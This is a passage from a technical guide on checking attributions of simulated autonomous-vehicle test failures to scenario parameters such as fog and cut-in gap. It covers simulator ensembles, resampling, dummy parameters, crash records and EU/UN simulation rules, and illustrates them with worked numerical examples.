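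Suppose 100 of 200 runs contain a scripted cut-in, and collisions occur in 40 of those runs and in 5 of the other 100. The cut-in appears to raise the collision rate by 35 percentage points, and its first-order index is 0.18. If real drivers making the cut-in would have avoided 24 of the 40 collisions by braking or turning back, the effect falls to 11 points and the index to 0.03. The script therefore exaggerates the effect the cut-in would have on the road more than threefold, and its index more than fivefold.

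Avoidability is a separate question about what the ego vehicle could have done. A collision that the ego vehicle could have avoided may still be very unlikely in real traffic, because the other driver would usually have prevented it.

A test on a real track can have the same weakness. In the experiment by Fremont and colleagues, the dummy followed a fixed movement, as the simulated pedestrian did. In one unsafe run, Apollo moved forward because it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The dummy could only continue in a straight line, but a real person might have walked around the car or stepped back. The scenario was unsafe both in simulation and on the track, but neither test could show how a real pedestrian would have reacted.

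Giving the NPCs a model of driver behaviour makes them react, but the attribution then depends on that model. If the simulated drivers always notice the ego vehicle and give way, cut-ins will look safer than they are. In the insurance study, pedestrians never crossed the road illegally, so the simulations couldn't test how an ADS responds to someone who steps out between parked cars.

### Combining several simulators

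One way to guard against failures caused by the simulator is to look for failures that occur in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* presents MultiSim, a method that runs every test in two simulators during the search. It favours tests that come close to failing in both and on which the two give similar results. The researchers then ran a sample of the failures in a third simulator, five times each, and called a failure valid only if it occurred every time.

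The MultiSim study tested three lane-keeping systems on winding roads, using the simulators BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey. On average, 70% of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 47% when the search used one simulator and a failure counted as valid only if it recurred in both of the others. An earlier method, which searched in two simulators separately and then compared the results, achieved 65%.

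The best combination of simulators depended on the driving system, so a pair that works well for one system may be a poor choice for another. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of the failures were valid for one system but only about 26% for a second. With BeamNG and Udacity, 80% were valid for the second system.

MultiSim filters out failures that may come from a single simulator, but it can also hide a real cause. Suppose one simulator models fog correctly in the cut-in example and the other ignores it. Their results differ in only one of the eight combinations, a cut-in with a wide gap and dense fog, which is the only one where fog matters. If the tester keeps only the failures that occur in both simulators, every remaining failure has a narrow gap and fog appears to have no effect, just as in the simulator that ignores it.

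Testers should therefore calculate the attribution separately for each simulator before combining the results, and look closely at parameters whose weights differ. The disagreements in MultiSim are also worth keeping because a classifier trained to predict them placed them mostly between the regions of passing and failing roads, where a small change in a parameter is most likely to change the verdict.

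### Using a fast simulator and a detailed one

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combines simulators mainly to save time. It uses a fast, simple simulator where that is likely to give the same verdict as a slow, detailed one. It works in four steps:

1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and note whether the verdicts agree.
2. Train a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario parameters.
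3. During the search, run a new scenario in the fast simulator if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and otherwise in the detailed one.
4. Confirm any failures from the fast simulator in the detailed one.

The researchers tested the driving system Autoware Mini in an emergency braking scenario and a cut-in, and the motion planner FrenetiX in a lane change. SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator, and needed 31% fewer detailed runs. It also found 1.6 times as many as a search with a surrogate model. Much of the gain came from mixing the two simulators. Compared with a version that chose between them at random, SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX.

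A high rate of agreement between simulators does little to support an attribution if they agree mainly on passes, because an attribution is meant to explain failures. In the data behind the classifier, the simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but nearly all of these were passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that at most about 7% of the scenarios that failed in at least one simulator failed in both.

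It is less clear which kind of disagreement was more common. Sorokin and colleagues write that the fast simulator missed failures more often than it reported false ones, but their precision and recall figures imply the opposite.

In the cut-in scenario, six searches using only the fast simulator, averaging about 610 tests each, found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found 129 on average, and SimFusion found 177. For Autoware Mini, the fast simulator uses a simple model of how the car moves and gives the driving software the exact positions of obstacles, so a parameter that acts through the sensors can't have its normal effect.

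An analyst should therefore not pool all the runs from such a search. Suppose the fast simulator ignores fog and handles 60% of the runs, regardless of their parameters. If fog raises the violation rate by 25 percentage points in the detailed simulator, the pooled runs will show an effect of only 10 points. In SimFusion, the choice of simulator depends on the parameters, which can distort the result further. It is safer to use only runs from the detailed simulator and to adjust for how the search chose them.

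SimFusion will still miss some failures. When a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator was rerun in the detailed one, 20% failed in the emergency braking scenario and 16% failed for FrenetiX. The detailed simulator for Autoware Mini was CARLA, so a "confirmed" failure there is one that occurs in CARLA. If CARLA models an effect badly, SimFusion will reproduce the error.

### When simulators share a simplification

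Agreement between simulators is good evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose there is an even chance that fog affects an ADS, and a simulator misses a real effect 20% of the time but never reports a false one. If one simulator finds no effect, the probability that fog matters is 0.2/(0.2 + 1) = 17%. If a second simulator with independent errors also finds none, the probability falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 1) = 4%. But if both simulators use the same fog model, the probability remains 17% after the second result.

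Simulators often share features. Udacity and Donkey, two of the three simulators in the MultiSim experiments, both use the Unity game engine and treat the car as a rigid body. The researchers also used the same sunny weather in all three so that the tests would be comparable. A failure that recurs in all three is less likely to come from one simulator's steering model, but the experiments provide no evidence about rain or fog.

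The scenario can also introduce an error that all the simulators share. If a tester runs the same scripted cut-in in three simulators, the NPC ignores the ego vehicle in each one, so all three may exaggerate the effect of the cut-in. Adding a fourth simulator would not help unless the tester also changed how the NPC behaves.

Borg and colleagues argue that if an ADS does not perform consistently in a second simulator, it would be overly optimistic to expect consistent results in the real world. Agreement between two simulators does not show that the result will hold in the real world, because both can be wrong. A second simulator is therefore most useful when it models the parameter being studied differently. For a claim about fog, that means a different calculation of how fog weakens the camera and lidar signals, preferably one that its developers have compared with measurements in real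 fog.

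## Checking an attribution before acting on it

An attribution may lead a company to rewrite its tracker or keep its vehicles off the road in fog, so it makes sense to try to disprove the attribution first. The four checks below start with the one that takes the least work.

| Check | Error it catches | Sign that the attribution has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the runs | The ranking is due to chance | The leading parameters often change places |
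| Add dummy parameters | The method gives credit to parameters that do nothing | A dummy scores about as high as the blamed parameter |
| Change the blamed parameter in fresh runs | The parameter has no effect, or an effect of a different size | The violation rate is outside the range predicted in advance |
| Repair the suspected defect and rerun the tests | The parameter is right but the defect is wrong | Failing scenarios fail as often as before, or passing ones begin to fail |

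All four checks use the same simulator, so they can't show whether it models fog badly. Finding that out requires a second simulator, a test track or data from real roads.

### Resampling the runs

The analyst resamples the finished runs at random with replacement, as when checking the precision of sensitivity indices, and repeats the whole analysis on each new sample, including any step that selected parameters or fitted a surrogate model. After a thousand samples, the analyst counts how often the parameter ranking changed.

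Suppose an analysis of 400 runs finds that fog raises the violation rate by 12 percentage points and a narrow gap raises it by 8. Each condition is present in half the runs, and the overall violation rate is about 20%. The standard error is then about 4 points for each effect and about 5.7 points for the difference between them. The narrow gap will have the larger estimated effect in roughly 24% of resamples. These runs are evidence that both conditions matter, but they don't establish which matters more. With 1,600 runs and the same effects, the order would change in only about 8% of resamples.

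If the tester ran each scenario several times, the analyst should resample whole scenarios with all their repeats. In a search log, the analyst should resample whole families of similar scenarios. Otherwise, 80 small variations of one collision count as 80 independent pieces of evidence, and the ranking looks more stable than it is.

Resampling doesn't remove bias. In the 1,000 search-generated runs described earlier, the plain comparison gives fog an effect of about 90 points in almost every resample, although the true average effect is 50.

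### Adding dummy parameters

Any importance that a dummy parameter receives is an error, but a single dummy may score low by luck. With 19 dummies, a parameter that does nothing has a 1 in 20 chance of outscoring them all.

Each dummy should have the same kind of values as the parameter it is compared with, because many tree-based methods favour parameters with many distinct values. A shuffled copy of the parameter's column is a simple choice. For a classifier or a table of lifts, the analyst can add the dummy after the runs finish. Morris screening and total indices need extra runs for each dummy, so the tester has to plan for them in advance.

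If a search finds one collision and produces 80 variations of it, a harmless setting from the first scenario may appear in all 80 and seem to cause violations. To detect this, the tester can include a dummy parameter, which has no effect on the simulation, among those the search varies and copies into new scenarios. A dummy added after the search would miss the problem.

Even then, dummies do not expose every harmless parameter. The harmless wet road that always accompanies fog, for example, would outscore them.

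### Changing the parameter in fresh runs

The numbers in this example are invented. Violations occur in 30% of runs, with fog in half of them. An analysis of a search log predicts that widening the lateral gap will cut the violation rate to 10%.

Before testing this, the tester works out which results would fit the prediction. At a true rate of 10%, 200 runs contain 20 violations on average, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4.2. About 95% of the time, the count will be between 12 and 28. The tester writes this range down beforehand, because it is easy to judge a result "close enough" after seeing it.

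The tester then makes 200 new runs, all with a wide gap and half with fog, and gets 48 violations, or 24%. That is more than six standard deviations above the predicted number, so the prediction has failed. The violation rate fell by 6 percentage points instead of 20, and even that drop may be due to chance. If the original 30% also came from 200 runs, the 95% interval for the reduction is −3 to 15 points.

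Nobody should change the vehicle's operating conditions on the strength of this analysis, but the failed prediction can help find the mistake. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **The baseline has changed.** The tester can rerun the original gap settings alongside the wide ones. If they now give 44% instead of 30%, widening the gap does lower the rate by 20 points, and only the starting level was wrong.
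- **The setting did not take effect.** The log may show that the NPC drifted closer than the tester had requested.
- **The gap stood in for another parameter.** Comparing the old and new wide-gap runs separately in fog and in clear weather can reveal this.

In this example, the comparison gives the answer:

| Wide-gap runs | Violations in fog | Violations in clear weather | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|
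| Search log | 42 of 100 (42%) | 48 of 800 (6%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
| Fresh runs | 42 of 100 (42%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |

The violation rate in each kind of weather is the same in both sets. The analysis went wrong because only one in nine wide-gap runs in the log had fog. If the analyst had weighted fog and clear weather equally, they would have predicted 24% from the log.

The table also suggests that wide-gap runs in clear weather will have a violation rate of 6%. The tester has already seen the fresh runs, so testing this prediction requires another 200. Between 6 and 18 violations would fit it. At 13 minutes per run, 200 runs take about 43 hours on one machine, which is little compared with the work wasted by repairing the wrong part of the software.

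If an analysis predicts how the violation rate changes across a parameter's range, the tester should try several values, including some near the boundary between passing and failing.

### Repairing the defect and rerunning the tests

A parameter can pass all these checks even if the developer blames the wrong defect for its effect. Repairing that defect tests the diagnosis. In the cut-in example, successfully repairing the tracker removes the effect of fog and lowers the violation rate from 3/8 to 1/4. If the violation rate falls but fog still has an effect, the change has done something else, such as making the vehicle slower everywhere. A rule against standing still, like the one in *Paracosm*, helps detect such a change.

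Repairing the tracker would double the gap's average effect, from 25 to 50 percentage points. Fog would no longer cause violations when the gap is wide, so the gap alone would determine the outcome of every cut-in. Someone who looked only at the gap's effect might mistake the increase for a sign that the repair had made the vehicle worse.

Rerunning only the scenarios that failed is misleading when some scenarios are flaky. Suppose that 40 of 300 scenarios always fail, 60 fail half the time, and 200 never fail. In the first round, about 70 fail. If the tester reruns all 300 without changing the software, about 15 of those 70 will pass and about 15 of the 230 that had passed will fail, so the total stays at about 70. A tester who reran only the 70 failing scenarios after a useless repair would wrongly conclude that it had removed about 21% of the failures.

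The tester should run the old and new software equally often on failing and passing scenarios. Some scenarios should be new to the developer, in case the repair works only for the examples they studied.

For perception software, recordings can replace some of the reruns. Werling and colleagues record the raw sensor data and the true positions of objects in test-track experiments, so engineers can feed the same data to each new software version. This works for measuring how far away a sensor detects a vehicle, but less well for testing a repair to the planner, because the car in the recording can't respond to the new plan.

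### Comparing the result with real crashes

Crash records can provide a check from outside the simulator. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, 2025) examines which attributes cause real collisions of automated vehicles, and whether synthetic scenarios include them in the right proportions. It compares 282 collisions that manufacturers reported in California with 1,049 from DeepScenario, a public set of simulated scenarios in which Baidu's Apollo drives in San Francisco.

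| Attribute | Real collisions | Synthetic collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| Dark, with street lights | 32.6% | 49.6% |
| Unusual road conditions, such as roadworks | 3.2% | 0% |
| Rear-end collision | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Side swipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

The proportions differ greatly, but Song and colleagues could not establish which attributes cause real collisions. They lacked data on exposure, meaning how much the vehicles had driven in each condition. Depending on the exposure, the same 14 collisions in rain could mean that rain is very dangerous or that it is protective:

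| Share of driving in rain (assumed) | Collision rate in rain compared with other weather |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 times as high |
| 5% | about the same |
| 18.6% | 0.23 times as high |

The last figure is the share of days with precipitation in San Francisco in 2023. It is a poor measure of exposure, because rain rarely lasts all day and companies may have done less testing in bad weather.

For the synthetic collisions, we know roughly how often each type of weather was simulated. DeepScenario used sunny and rainy weather equally, and almost exactly half of its collisions happened in rain, so rain seems to have had hardly any effect on the collision rate. Either Apollo coped well with rain or the simulator modelled rain badly. DeepScenario's first author told Song and colleagues that the simulator's weather was noticeably unrealistic.

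Rain's high share of the synthetic collisions, 49.2%, reflects how often the tester chose rain, so it is not a valid estimate of the share of real collisions that happen in rain.

Crash records also leave out most near misses, and what they include depends on the reporting rules. In 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, asked to renew its national crash reporting programme with reduced requirements. After such a change, the number of reports could fall even if the number of crashes did not. In 13 of the Californian reports, the road surface was missing, and Song and colleagues filled it in from the weather, so part of the link between rain and wet roads in their data comes from their assumption.

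Finally, the reports include few collisions of some types. Only one of the 282 collisions involved a pedestrian, and only 14 happened in rain. Even if we treat the reports as a random sample, the 95% interval for the share in rain runs from 3% to 8%. Fourteen collisions are very unlikely to be enough to measure an interaction between rain and lateral distance.

Larger collections have similar limits. *Deciphering the Crash Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Explainable AI* (2026) used SHAP values to rank factors in 1,278 crashes drawn from federal and Californian records and news reports. The type of operator was the best predictor of severe injury. Road type was the best predictor of whether a crash involved a pedestrian or cyclist, but only 8.2% of the crashes involved one. The study presents its results as associations, and since it includes only crashes, it can't show what makes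 a crash more likely. The records also lack software versions, so a defect that developers fixed years ago may still affect the ranking.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios*, collected 615 Californian crash reports and kept 322. They found that rear-end crashes were associated with lighting and the types of location and traffic control. For crashes at junctions, they looked for causes in the written descriptions and identified habitual traffic violations and wrong expectations of what others would do. This analysis of the descriptions is closer to an explanation than a table of weather and light, but it relies on accounts by the companies whose vehicles crashed.

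Despite their limits, crash records can show which parameters a simulation has left out. Some of the Californian collisions happened in fog, at roadworks or on roads with holes, and DeepScenario varied none of these conditions. An analyst should also be concerned if a condition ranked as harmless in simulation keeps appearing in real crashes.

A company can check an attribution better with its own logs, which may show how far its vehicles drove in each condition. If 5% of the driving was in rain and rain doubled the collision rate, about 27 of 282 collisions would happen in rain, compared with 14 if rain had no effect.

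### What regulators and standards require

The European Union has detailed rules on simulation evidence, but they do not require manufacturers to validate attributions of violations to scenario parameters. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of driving systems for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that its simulation tools are credible. Among other things, it must:

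- store every version of the tools that produced data for certification, and trace each result to its version and setup
- describe the assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty
- compare the simulation with real measurements, and justify the difference it tolerates
- measure the variance of any random models, and make it possible to repeat their runs exactly
- find the parameters with the most influence on the simulation's output, using sensitivity analysis, and calibrate them carefully
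- estimate the uncertainty in the results, and add safety margins where necessary

The manufacturer collects this evidence in a "simulation handbook", and the approval authority may run its own physical tests. CARLA might not meet the requirement for exact repetition.

The sensitivity analysis concerns the accuracy of the simulation model. It might show, for example, that the assumed loss in a radar system strongly affects the results. A manufacturer could meet every requirement on the list and still attribute violations to the lateral gap when they depend mostly on fog. The European Commission's March 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, added rules for automated parking but left the credibility assessment unchanged.

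The 2022 regulation also requires yearly reports on safety-related events per hour of operation or kilometre driven. These reports must show that the vehicles' performance is consistent with their pre-release assessment. They provide the overall exposure that Californian crash reports lack, but the regulation does not require a breakdown by weather or traffic.

At the United Nations, a forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two sets of rules, under separate international agreements, and they do not take effect in the same way:

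- **Global Technical Regulation No. 26.** The forum adopted it on 24 June, according to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*. Each country must then decide how much of it to put into national law. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, a country that cannot adopt it must give its reasons in writing.
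- **A UN Regulation on vehicle approval.** This was not yet in force in early December 2026. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027.

Both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe) and monitoring on the road than on strict tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, by London, an engineer at a simulator company, summarises the draft of the global regulation. Manufacturers would have to document the limits and numerical errors of their simulations and explain any differences from real-world results. The summary mentions no minimum accuracy or duty to validate attributions.

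Draft guidance on the UN rules comes closer to such a check. A version published by GlobalAutoRegs would let assessors vary the initial conditions and parameter ranges to see whether the manufacturer's evidence is representative. In the invented example, an assessor could ask for wide-gap runs with more fog and discover the mistake. The guidance was still under revision in September 2026.

Under ISO 21448, developers identify potential triggering conditions and evaluate whether the system responds acceptably. They can establish that fog leads to hazardous behaviour without measuring its share of the violations. Werling and colleagues consider sensitivity analysis and stochastic simulation essential, and criticise the standard for doing no more than mentioning them. In their own framework, engineers use designed experiments and confidence intervals to select the factors that affect a sensor.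 If they are unsure about a factor, they keep it or run more experiments.

### What a report must state

Regulators leave it largely to the manufacturer to validate attributions, so readers must be able to judge that validation from the report. The table lists what the report should state, with entries for the invented gap analysis.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | How much would the violation rate change if we widened the gap? The report does not say what was decisive in any single run. |
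| Parameters and ranges | Lateral gap from 0.5 to 2.5 metres; fog absent or dense. Every run has a cut-in, in daylight on a dry road. |
| Assumed frequencies | Fog in half the runs, to test the ADS. Fog is much rarer on the road. |
| Violation | Any contact between the ego vehicle and an NPC, including collisions that no driver could avoid. |
| Versions | ADS build 4.2, simulator release 7.1 and the computers that ran them, with all settings in an attached file. |
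| Runs and repeats | 200 new scenarios, run once each. A separate noise check ran 30 scenarios ten times each. |
| Result and uncertainty | Violation rate of 24% with a wide gap (95% interval 18% to 30%). Reduction of 6 points (−3 to 15). |
| Checks | The original prediction of 10% failed because the search log had too few wide-gap runs with fog. Nobody has yet tested the new prediction of 6% in clear weather. |

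An attribution should be reported with its question first, so that readers know whether the numbers describe an association, the effect of a change, or the cause of a single crash.

The report should also list the parameters that stayed fixed, such as the dry road in the example. If the developer updates the ADS, the numbers still describe build 4.2, so someone must repeat at least the fresh runs before applying the numbers to the new version.
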